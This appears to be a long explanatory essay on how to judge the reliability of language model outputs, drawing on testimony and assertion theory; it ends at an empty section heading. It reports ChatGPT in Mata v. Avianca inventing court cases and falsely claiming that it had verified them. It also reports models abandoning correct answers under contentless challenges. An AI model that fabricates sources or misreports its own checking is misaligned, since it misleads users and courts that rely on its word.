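# Epistemic standards for judging the validity of language model outputs

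## What a model output is and three ways to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs on very large collections of writing and offer them to the public as chatbots, which reply to typed questions in ordinary prose. People use them to draft legal briefs, look up facts, summarise documents and write software. Epistemic standards are the tests that a claim should pass before someone believes or relies on it. Philosophers worked out most of these tests for human speakers and measuring instruments. A language model is not clearly either one, and there is no agreement on which tests its replies should pass.

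An output is the text a model produces in reply to what someone gives it. An exchange is a series of turns between a person and a model in which later outputs depend on earlier ones. The validity of an output is how suitable it is to rely on for a given purpose, which includes both whether it is true and how well it is supported.

### How an output arises

A model works on tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A typical vocabulary holds between 50,000 and 200,000 of them. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the example of the words "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text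 and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

The picking step is called sampling, and a setting called temperature (τ) controls how much chance enters into it. Temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of τ = 1, the probabilities don't change, and "participants" is 1.33 times as likely as "women". At τ = 0.5 the ratio rises to 1.78, and at τ = 2 it falls to about 1.15. At τ = 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

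The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token of existing text well. They then train it further on sample dialogues and on human ratings of its replies, which makes the kind of answer that people prefer more probable. Many recent models also use the same loop to generate working text before the reply, and the reply then depends on that text too. The model doesn't look anything up in the basic loop. If the training text mentions a fact often, the true continuation will usually be the probable one. It may not be for a rare date or a particular citation, and the model can produce an invented reference by the same procedure that produces real ones.

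In a conversation, the model runs the same loop on a longer text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the standard interface as stateless, which means the programmer's software sends the entire conversation again with each new turn. (A feature still in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes, so that later requests carry only the new messages.) Programmers can also write the earlier replies themselves, and the model will continue from them. When a user types "are you sure?", the model receives its previous answer as text, followed by the question, and computes a probable continuation. It can access the earlier turns only through this text, up to a maximum length called the context window.

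### Search, code and supplied documents

Many chatbots can now use tools. Barolo illustrates the steps with a question about today's weather in Vienna. The model generates a short piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs, in this case a weather service and the city. The application around the model runs the function and adds the result to the context, which the model then uses to generate its reply. Web search and code execution work the same way. A model without tools has only what it retained from training data, which ends at a cutoff date. When a model uses a tool, its answer depends partly on something outside the model, such as a database or a program, that a person can also inspect.

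The last step is still sampling, though, and a model can depart from a document it has been given. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about supplied documents, including questions about things that did not exist. Under the best conditions, the best model made up answers to 1.19% of the questions about nonexistent things. Other leading models did so for 5–7%, and the median model for about 25%. With 200,000 tokens of context, no model stayed below 10%. These figures are not error rates for ordinary questions.

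Faithfulness means that an output agrees with the document or input it should be based on, and factuality means that it agrees with how the world is. A summary that accurately repeats an article's mistakes is faithful but not factual. "Hallucination" is the usual word for fluent output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact, although researchers dispute its exact definition.

### A request for a court decision

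Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a court decision that supports a legal point. The output contains the name of a decision, with a court, a year and a page in the law reports. The user then asks for evidence that the decision exists. The next output contains either a claim that it does, perhaps adding that it is in a legal database, or a retraction and an apology.

Something very close to this happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit by an airline passenger whose knee was hit by a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed legal authority for the claim that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) lists the prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue the point, and it did so without citing a case. He then typed requests such as "show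 me more cases", and ChatGPT described decisions that no court had issued. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, dated 2019. The law report page and docket number that ChatGPT gave for it each belong to another case.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Magnus (2025) points out in *On trusting chatbots* that ChatGPT had not consulted these databases and had no way to. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty. A chatbot with a search tool could have opened the law reports, so the example now has several versions, including one in which the case is real but the chatbot retracts the citation anyway.

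### True, justified, fit to act on

Checking whether a citation is true means checking whether the decision exists, whether the court held what the output attributes to it, and whether that holding supports the user's point. A citation can pass one of these checks and fail another. The invented *Varghese* opinion cited several real decisions by their correct names and page numbers, but Castel found that they did not contain the quoted words or did not support the propositions they were cited for.

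A reader can also believe something true for a bad reason. For example, someone may accept a citation because the prose sounds like a lawyer's, and the case may happen to be real. People who write fluently about a subject tend to know it, but Magnus argues that this doesn't hold for chatbots, because their training produces expert style whether or not the content is right. Citations are also a weak cue until someone opens them. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, trace a path from question to response to citation to source to validation. This path can fail because the citation may not exist or the source may not support the claim. They also report an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which even random citations raised users' trust.

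Philosophers have long disagreed about what counts as a good reason. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. Internalists also require the believer to have access to the reasons. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the internalist side and argues that chatbots increasingly meet the reliabilist criteria but not the internalist ones. For the court citation, a reliabilist would ask how often this model gets such citations right, while an internalist would ask how the user could defend the citation without appealing to the chatbot.

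An output's fitness to act on, unlike its truth, depends on what it will be used for. A doubtful case name may be good enough to start a search in a law library but useless in a signed brief. Clark and colleagues, borrowing from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, describe a tradeoff between error (believing something false) and ignorance (missing something true). They give each user a number between 0 and 1, where 0 puts avoiding false information first and 1 puts coverage first. A number near 1 suits a researcher who will open every case. An output can also be unfit for use even though it is true and the reader has excellent grounds for believing it, because a higher court has since overruled the decision.

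### Testimony, assertion, computation

Testimony is telling someone something in a way that lets them come to know it on the speaker's word. Magnus reports the standard view that a trustworthy witness must be both competent and sincere. If a colleague recommends *Varghese*, the user wonders whether she has read it and whether she means what she says. Sincerity presupposes that a speaker has beliefs that can differ from what she says, and Magnus doubts that chatbots have beliefs in the usual sense. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) adds other ordinary ingredients of testimony, including defeaters, which are reasons that would cancel the hearer's trust, and a speaker who takes responsibility. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers supplied a defeater when they stated in their reply brief that they could not find most of the cases.

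People treat chatbots somewhat like witnesses. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) uses a distinction from the philosopher Edward Craig between an informant, whom one can question and hold to account, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. Users argue with chatbots, as they would not with a thermometer, and take "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction. Whether they are right to do so is a question for theories of testimony.

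To assert a claim is to put it forward as true and become answerable for it. Someone who asserts that a court decision exists must give reasons if challenged, or retract the claim. Applying this standard to an output therefore means working out who has that duty. It might be the model, the company that runs it, the user who passes the claim on, or nobody. For Magnus, the difficulty is whether a claim can be credible "when there is no author who has asserted it". Philosophers disagree about what a speaker must know or undertake to assert something. The court in *Mata* did not need to settle that question, because two lawyers and their firm had submitted the citations.

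Under the third standard, an output is the result of a computation, and the user treats it like a reading from an instrument. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues class chatbots as cognitive artifacts, which are tools that help people perform mental tasks. They treat the beliefs users form from chatbots as a kind of instrument-based belief, but note that chatbots differ from other instruments in that users can ask follow-up questions and contest an answer. Under this standard, the user judges an output by how often the process that produced it gives correct results and whether anyone can check that process.

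It is almost impossible for an ordinary user to check a model's steps, because they involve billions of numbers and most companies do not disclose their training data. Philosophers use the term epistemic opacity for a person's inability to follow or check a process step by step. Checking the result, such as an answer about the law, may take a minute in a law library. Magnus argues that a single percentage for how often chatbots are right makes no sense, because the rate varies with the chatbot, its version, the topic and the wording of the question. Anyone giving a usable figure would have to specify all four.

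The same output can meet one standard and fail another. A citation from a well-tested search tool, with a working link to the full opinion, does well when judged as a computation, even if no speaker sincerely asserts it. A lawyer who confidently misremembers a citation is accountable for it, but the citation is still wrong.

### The same question on another day, and the next turn

The standards so far have been applied to one fixed output, but a model can answer the same question differently each time. Sampling alone produces this variation at any temperature above 0, and in practice it can persist at 0. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after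 which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because of the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which it adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences that can change which token the model picks. When the team fixed the order of the additions, which slowed generation somewhat, all 1,000 responses were identical.

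The difference between the Feynman texts was harmless because Queens is in New York City. Inconsistent answers to legal questions can matter more. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave leading models of the time 500 questions drawn from real cases, each with the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked which party should win. Even at temperature 0, a model sometimes picked a different party when asked the identical question again.

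The model behind a name can also change over weeks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name that the provider could point to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Drift is often milder. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several chatbots' scores for presidential actions moved by 0.46 to 0.62 on average over 25 days, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 that separated them from other models on a single day. Sometimes a test cannot be repeated. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) audited four models, but only one was still offered under the same name at the second round.

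A model can also retract an earlier answer in a later turn. *Who Flips?* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a model reaches the correct answer from whether it keeps that answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. In the experiments in *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges that contained no new information turned correct answers into incorrect ones, while neither challenging nor asking again corrected answers that were initially wrong. The user who asks for evidence of the court decision and gets an apology has therefore learned little about whether the decision exists, and a firm defence may be no more informative, as Schwartz found.

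This complicates all three standards. A witness who retracts a statement usually has a reason, so the hearer gives the retraction weight. When a chatbot gives two conflicting outputs, it is unclear which should count as its testimony. A speaker who withdraws an assertion no longer has to defend it, but a user may already have filed the chatbot's first answer with a court. Under the third standard, asking once and asking and then challenging the answer are different procedures, so each needs its own reliability figure.

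Earlier turns in a conversation shape later ones even when the user doesn't challenge the model's answers. In 2023, Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers, and it replied that it had no information. When he instead began with a better-known related argument and then asked how the two were connected, it produced several paragraphs that were often badly wrong. Similarly, by the time Schwartz asked for cases, the conversation already contained ChatGPT's statement that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and the model generated its list of decisions from text that included that statement.

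## Arguments for and against treating outputs as testimony

Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or the law comes from what other people have told them. Philosophers largely agree that testimony can provide knowledge, but they disagree about how. Some say the hearer must have grounds for trusting the speaker. Others say the hearer is entitled to believe the speaker by default, and still others focus on what the speaker contributes. Each account leads to a different assessment of the chatbot's court citation.

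### What the hearer needs

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that people are right to believe witnesses only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. This position is usually called reductionism, because it reduces testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states that reductionism requires the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no unanswered reason to doubt the testimony.

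Global reductionists want reasons for trusting testimony in general. Such general reasons don't help the user with the court citation, since most of the testimony she has encountered came from people. Local reductionists want reasons for trusting this speaker, on this kind of subject, on this occasion. A user would have such reasons if she had looked up the last forty citations from the same chatbot and found them all in the law reports. Schwartz got no such reasons by asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, because the answer came from the source in doubt.

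C. A. J. Coady, an Australian philosopher, objects that the reductionist requirement is circular, because checking one person's word means relying on someone else's, which needs checking in turn. The objection applies to the law library too, since a printed law report is also somebody's word about what a court decided. A strict reductionist would therefore have trouble justifying almost any belief about case law, whether or not a chatbot was involved.

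Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what people say unless she has a reason not to. Thomas Reid pointed out that children trust their parents long before they can check anyone's record. He thought people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Coady argues that nobody could begin to learn an unknown language without assuming that its speakers mostly say true things about their surroundings.

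If ChatGPT counts as a speaker, this view would have entitled Schwartz to believe that *Varghese* was real until the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find it. But the reasons for the default don't easily apply to ChatGPT. Reid's reason depends on human honesty. Coady's depends on a link between a speaker's words and her surroundings, whereas a reader understands ChatGPT's English because people have long used English to talk about the world. Being able to read the citation is no evidence that the program keeps track of court decisions. Some versions of the view are broader. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* discusses Peter Graham's principle that any belief from a "(seeming) speaker" who seems to present something as true has some justification, and a chatbot meets that description.

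Even so, a hearer can have a defeater without noticing it. Philosophers count a reason for doubt as a defeater if she would have it had she inquired as she should. A lawyer today ought to know that chatbots have invented cases, so she loses the default entitlement to trust a chatbot's citations before she reads the reply. Reductionists and anti-reductionists therefore give nearly the same advice about case citations from a chatbot without a search tool. They still differ on questions where the user has no reason to expect errors.

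Even a true answer may not give the user knowledge. Suppose she picks one case from a model's list, and it happens to be the only real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar situation, in which someone happens to meet the one reliable speaker in a crowd of unreliable ones. Many philosophers deny that this person gains knowledge, though some don't share the intuition.

### What the speaker contributes

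On the assurance view, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend, a speaker who tells someone something not only supplies evidence but also takes responsibility for its truth and invites the hearer to trust her. ChatGPT's statement that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" is worded as an assurance, but it's hard to see who gave it. If anybody did, it was the company, and that depends on whether a company makes assertions through its chatbot. The clear assurance in *Mata* came from Schwartz's colleague, the lawyer who signed the filing that cited *Varghese*.

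The social epistemologist Sanford Goldberg argues that even a real assurance leaves the hearer with duties. A client may rely on her lawyer about the law, but she still has to choose the lawyer sensibly. By the same reasoning, a company's guarantee for a legal chatbot would not excuse a user who chose the product carelessly.

Jennifer Lackey argues that whether people can learn from a statement depends on its reliability, not on whether the speaker believes it. She describes a biology teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because the school board requires it. Lackey holds that the pupils come to know what they are taught, since the lessons are reliable. Robert Audi doubts this, because the pupils are taking the word of someone who will deceive them when her job depends on it. One could also reply that the school board is the real testifier and the teacher only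 passes on its message.

This is the most promising theory for anyone who thinks a chatbot can give knowledge, because it doesn't require the chatbot to believe anything. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, similarly argues that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. But the teacher is reliable because people who know biology wrote the curriculum and the board makes her follow it. A chatbot that copies a citation from a legal database is in much the same position, while one that generates a citation from its training alone has nothing comparable to keep it accurate. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* makes a general version of this comparison, arguing that models reliably transmit information that people have already justified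 by reflection.

Lackey also requires the hearer to have positive reasons for believing the testimony. In another of her examples, an alien drops what looks like a diary in English about events on its home planet. The finder has no reason to doubt it, but also no reason to think that the text is English or that it isn't ironic. Lackey says the finder isn't justified in believing it. Her critics reply that nobody demands such reasons before trusting their eyes in a strange place. A first-time chatbot user is better off than the finder, since she knows that the text is English and roughly how it was produced, but she can't tell from this how often its citations are real.

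### Can a model know anything?

Many philosophers hold that testimony only passes knowledge on, so a hearer can't learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it. Lackey's teacher is meant to be a counterexample. Anyone who still accepts the principle has to ask whether a model knows things. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people this question in *Defining Knowledge*. About half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. The answers below leave out people who were undecided or found the question unclear.

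| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

These groups are small, and eleven per cent of the philosophers is only about six people. They were judging the models of 2024, so the survey now records past opinion.

Part of the disagreement was about the word "know". Respondents also rated five definitions of knowledge. Philosophers most supported defining it as true belief reached through intellectual virtue, which roughly means aiming at the truth and succeeding because of that aim. This definition won agreement from 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. Fierro and colleagues concede that nobody has settled how to test whether a model meets it. The groups divided over a definition that requires only true belief, with 52%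 of computer scientists in favour and 49% of philosophers against.

Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge alone. Fierro and colleagues asked a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about the platypus. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals don't lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. The model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals under a strict version of the true-belief definition, which requires a believer's other beliefs to be consistent with the claim. It does know this if knowledge is justified true belief, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals.

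Most of these philosophers denied that models knew anything. This rules out learning from models by testimony only if the transmission principle is right that speakers must know something to pass on knowledge of it. Examples involving ordinary machines challenge that principle. Christopher Green describes a computer-generated phone call from a credit card company about suspicious activity on an account. The customer can surely learn from the call that something is wrong. Defenders of the principle can answer that she does learn it, but not by testimony. Green thinks this adds a needless category, since her belief has the same content and standing as if a clerk had called, and she formed it by the same ability.

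### Nobody behind the text

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the user TsviBT imagines two people who follow different lines of thought but publish identical texts. TsviBT argues that the difference matters even though readers see only the words, because readers want to engage with the thinking that produced them.

When a person states something publicly, she stakes some reputation on it. Others track how often she is right on each subject and trust her less when she is wrong. They can ask what she meant, what she considered and rejected, and where she is unsure. She also keeps thinking, so they may later hear that she has run a test or changed her mind. TsviBT claims that, as of 2025, there was no thinker behind a model's text to do any of this.

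The point about reputation needs qualification, because people do keep records of how well models perform, and a company can lose customers over a bad record. But no speaker considers that record when making the next claim. Users can also question a chatbot about its reply, though experiments are needed to determine whether its answers reveal its grounds for that reply.

TsviBT also wants to be able to trace claims to their origin. Suppose David is about to shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If both are repeating what Eve told them, David has only one witness. A model's reply usually doesn't show which texts shaped it, so a user who gets the same answer from two chatbots can't tell whether both answers come from the same source.

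The essay mainly criticizes people who publish a chatbot's text as their own, rather than people who consult one. TsviBT argues that someone who hasn't investigated a surprising claim in the text doesn't know enough to post it, that someone who has investigated it could write something better themselves, and that there is little reason to post text that contains nothing surprising. The argument holds whether or not models have minds, because even a thinking machine's text would not be the testimony of the person who posted it. It therefore applies less to Schwartz's reading of the list of cases in *Mata* than to the filing, in which a lawyer vouched for those cases to the court.

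### Replies to TsviBT

One commenter compared two imaginary posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. The second is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If a model wrote both posts, the veterans' accounts would be worthless, but the number would keep its value because all that matters is whether it is correct.

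Sorting outputs this way is better than asking whether all of them are testimony. A case name with a page reference is close to the number, because a reader can look it up. A statement that somebody has already looked it up is close to the veterans' stories, because it has no value unless the check took place. ChatGPT gave Schwartz both kinds of output. It named *Varghese*, which he could at least search for, and according to Magnus it also told him that it had double-checked.

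Other commenters argued that models do investigate. One had given GPT-5 a scientific task and watched it write code, correct itself and look for information. He said it failed only to learn from the exchange, because nobody had updated its weights. TsviBT answered that "investigate" was meant to describe inquiry that ends in new and interesting concepts. A critic called this an overclaim and granted only that models don't *consistently* seek to investigate. The critic's position is stronger, since running code to test an answer is investigation in the ordinary sense. The claim that models don't investigate is also the part of the essay that progress in the models is most likely to undermine.

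Another reply was that the objection to passing off a model's text as one's own does not depend on a theory of machine minds. It applies almost equally to having a human ghostwriter expand a rough draft, which worried people less because ghostwriters were expensive.

Much writing with models is collaborative. The commenters had an example in a LessWrong post whose author had produced the text with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited it heavily. One of them picked out two first-person passages, including a remark about the author's teenage years online, as the kind that a model must not invent. The author then published his original draft, which contained both passages word for word. TsviBT allows for such cases by saying that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the text. But the amount of editing is a poor measure of how well someone has checked the text. A lawyer might rewrite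 every sentence of a model's draft and still leave in an invented citation, or might check every line and find nothing to change.

### How readers weigh a source

Magnus considers how readers decide whether to believe a text, rather than what is behind it. He describes five methods people use to judge claims they find online. They ask whether the source has authority, whether the text reads as if written by someone who knows the subject, and whether the content is plausible. They also test the source on matters they already know about and compare it with other sources.

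Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have authority because it has a model of what people write but not of the world they write about. He considers an objection based on a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a GPT model on records of Othello games and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that this model had seen only games, whereas a chatbot's representation of the board would compete with everything else written about Othello, including Shakespeare's play. This is a reasonable worry about how errors arise, but it doesn't establish how often they occur, which a reader of citations needs to know.

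The other methods work little better. Writing like an expert is no sign that a chatbot is accurate. Implausible content is a reason to reject a claim, as when ChatGPT said that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Plausible content is much weaker support when the source doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions, and the fabricated case *Varghese* sounded plausible. Testing a chatbot on topics the user knows is also misleading. ChatGPT explained the well-known argument about inductive risk quite well but then got the related thesis wrong. Magnus thinks that comparing answers from several chatbots is little better than consulting one.

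Magnus concludes that it is unclear how a reader should go about trusting chatbots, not that they can never be trusted. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. If a chatbot now links to the court decision it cites, a reader can apply all five methods to the linked page, but she is then trusting the law report rather than the chatbot. For a local reductionist, Magnus has removed most of the everyday reasons for believing a chatbot's unsupported claims. Measured error rates are still a reason to believe them, of the kind people have for trusting an instrument.

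### Theories built around people

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) argues that chatbots fail the usual tests for testimony because philosophers designed those tests for humans. He finds that the literature assumes a testifier intends to testify, can be assessed as a rational and responsible agent, and is someone a hearer can trust and be betrayed by. Even Lackey, whose theory seems to allow for testimony from machines, writes that testimonial beliefs come from persons. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers may believe what they hear.

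Her concession suggests that the question of whether something is testimony has been confused with the question of whether a hearer can learn from it. Freiman also notes that philosophers already relax the first assumption for people. Sylvia Plath's diaries were published after her death, and readers learn from them although she may not have intended to tell them anything.

He proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", as a remedy. To qualify, an output must state a proposition or let the hearer infer one. An AI must generate it and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other person directly involved. Receiving it must also feel similar to receiving a human's testimony. An answer about vaccine numbers that a virtual assistant composes from a health agency's data qualifies, but a defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads doesn't, and neither does a brother's text message read out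 by a phone.

Under Freiman's full definition, a user gains knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the proposition is true. The definition has no reliability condition, so, taken literally, a user who picks the one real case from a list of otherwise invented ones would count as having knowledge. It works better as a description of how users form beliefs than as an account of when those beliefs are justified. Although Freiman complains about human-centred theories, he agrees that chatbots have no intentions and can't be responsible. He traces responsibility to the people and institutions behind them but doesn't say how they should share it.

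Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, doubts that new categories help anyone decide what to believe. He proposes to keep the existing concept of testimony and reason about AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers, as scientists use a model of one thing to study another. The conclusions apply only where AI systems and human testifiers are alike in relevant respects. For example, a lawyer could treat the chatbot's citation like a tip from a junior colleague with a known error rate and conclude that she must look it up, but she could not assume that the chatbot, like a colleague, would be ashamed to invent a case.

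### Informants and sources

Miranda Fricker developed Craig's distinction between informants and mere sources of information. She describes informants as "epistemic agents who convey information" and sources as states of affairs from which an inquirer can glean it.

Petruzella argues that people already treat chatbots as informants. They argue with chatbots, expect them to be consistent and get annoyed when they are evasive, and companies encourage this by building products that apologise and speak in the first person. His evidence is readers' own experience, product design and the rules that schools and newsrooms have written about AI, rather than formal social science. His main concern is that people assess a chatbot's statement about the Battle of Hastings on its merits, but dismiss its statements about its own inner states without assessing them. He thinks that if people treat a chatbot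 as an informant on history, they need a principled reason not to do so on other subjects.

One objection is that people also talk to their cars. Petruzella replies that either the practice is genuinely testimonial and brings obligations with it, or it is a pretence and people should ask why they keep it up. But a practice can also be sincere and mistaken. Schwartz questioned ChatGPT as one would question an informant, and the confirmation he got had no evidential value. Petruzella also says that people tentatively trust chatbots on factual matters because they can check the answers against the facts. That is how people treat a thermometer.

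## Arguments about whether a model can assert

Theories of testimony mostly concern when a hearer may believe what someone tells her, while theories of assertion concern what a speaker needs before she makes a claim and what she owes people afterwards. If a chatbot's court citation is an assertion, then somebody has made it, and the user can ask them to back it up.

### What a speaker needs and what she owes

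The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that speakers must assert only what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* lists the main evidence for this knowledge norm. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds wrong, although both halves could be true. Hearers challenge claims with "How do you know that?", which presupposes that the speaker does know. And it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that her lottery ticket lost based only on the odds, however long. If the lottery example is right, someone who knows only that 99 in 100 of a chatbot's citations are real may not be entitled to assert that a particular one is real.

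Many philosophers find the knowledge norm too strict. Suppose a man reads 4:35 off a café clock that stopped days ago, and by luck it is 4:35. He doesn't know the time, but he seems to do nothing wrong in telling it to someone who asks. A weaker norm requires only that the claim be true, but it gives the wrong result for a cat owner who says she has a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just taken it. Defenders of both norms answer that she broke the rule but has a good excuse. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey instead require only that the claim be reasonable to believe. By their norm, neither the cat owner nor the man in the café did anything wrong, but they still have to explain what is defective about a false assertion.

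Experiments now tend to support the reasonable-belief norm. John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and most said she should not tell a guest that she owns one. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel pointed out that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes wrong, and that asking whether she should say it is different from asking whether she may. When they changed both features, most participants said she may. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann later found that participants had taken "should" to mean what would serve Maria's aims.

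A chatbot's claim about an invented court decision breaks both the truth norm and the knowledge norm. This doesn't show that chatbots don't assert, because liars and careless people also break these norms and still make assertions. The harder question is whether the norms apply to chatbots at all.

Robert Brandom defines asserting a claim as taking on a duty to defend it against legitimate challenges and licensing hearers to repeat it and draw conclusions from it. John MacFarlane adds that the speaker may pass a challenge on to someone whose assertion she relied on, but can otherwise escape this duty only by withdrawing the claim. However, commitment may not be enough for assertion. In Peter Pagin's counterexample, a speaker formally declares that she is committing herself to the claim that black swans exist. This commits her to the claim, but she seems to have announced a commitment without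 saying anything about swans. Similarly, a company could guarantee every citation its chatbot produces without asserting any of them.

### Function and sanctions

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots assert. First, part of a chatbot's function is arguably to inform, and people keep using chatbots because the answers are accurate often enough. Second, chatbots switch between kinds of speech. People object to an invented case in reply to a legal question but not in a short story, and complaints about hallucination presuppose that difference. Third, chatbots mostly behave as asserters should, in that they explain their claims, avoid blatant contradiction and retract when corrected. This last reason is weaker than it looks, because an asserter should retract when someone shows her that she is wrong, whereas the models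 in *Not One Belief* gave up correct answers after challenges that contained no new information.

The traditional objections concern a model's mental capacities. On many accounts, a speaker who asserts something must understand her words, be able to believe or disbelieve them, and intend her hearer to recognise what she is doing. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, instead require that an entity's outputs have a descriptive function and that the agents it interacts with be able to impose sanctions on it.

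A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs have no function beyond being probable continuations. Further training for correctness, or for agreement with sources, may give them a descriptive function. Butlin and Viebahn argue that such a model still can't be sanctioned. Sanctions work only if hearers keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do track how reliable chatbots are, and human ratings shape a chatbot's later behaviour, but a chatbot has no interests that a bad reputation could harm.

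To show that the third condition matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its record of wrong readings, yet it seems absurd to say that it asserts the temperature.

Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks much besides interests. It can't explain or defend a reading, and it doesn't switch between asserting and joking. If an engineer added these abilities, the intuition that it can't assert would weaken, so the example doesn't show that the lack of interests is what prevents assertion. It is also unclear why a sanction has to hurt. If its purpose is to keep speakers accurate, retraining does that painlessly. Butlin and Viebahn's best answer is probably that an assertion gives the hearer a right to complain to the speaker, and there is little point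 in complaining if nothing can matter to the speaker.

### Speaking for somebody else

Perhaps somebody else asserts things through the chatbot. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. When she asks for the flour, she is making her father's request. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines. The department takes responsibility for every fine the system issues, so the fines are the department's speech acts.

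General-purpose chatbots fit this model badly. The father wanted flour, but nobody at OpenAI had *Varghese* in mind or wanted to tell Schwartz anything about the Montreal Convention. Unlike the police department, a company that tells users to check its chatbot's answers has not endorsed them in advance. Butlin and Viebahn also object that a chatbot composes its replies, which makes it more like an envoy who can choose her words than someone who reads out a script. The script reader is only a conduit, but the envoy makes her own assertions about what the person she represents believes. To do the same, a chatbot would need the very abilities that the proxy theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

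Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the party legally responsible for a chatbot often isn't the one who owes the user an answer. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that goes on learning in its owner's home. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. If Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it makes no sense to resent Amazon, which could neither predict nor control the remark and had been open about the device needing time to learn. That leaves nobody who owes her a correction. Löhr concludes that people must either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots don't really speak.

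Löhr's argument is less convincing for the court citation. A company can't predict that its chatbot will invent *Varghese*, but it can predict that some citations will be invented and can measure how many. The maker of a chatbot whose weights stay fixed between releases also has more control over it than Amazon has over the Alexa he describes. But he is right that being responsible for a product with a known error rate differs from asserting each of its errors. He says that Amazon would be liable for a defective Alexa.

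### Assertion by degrees

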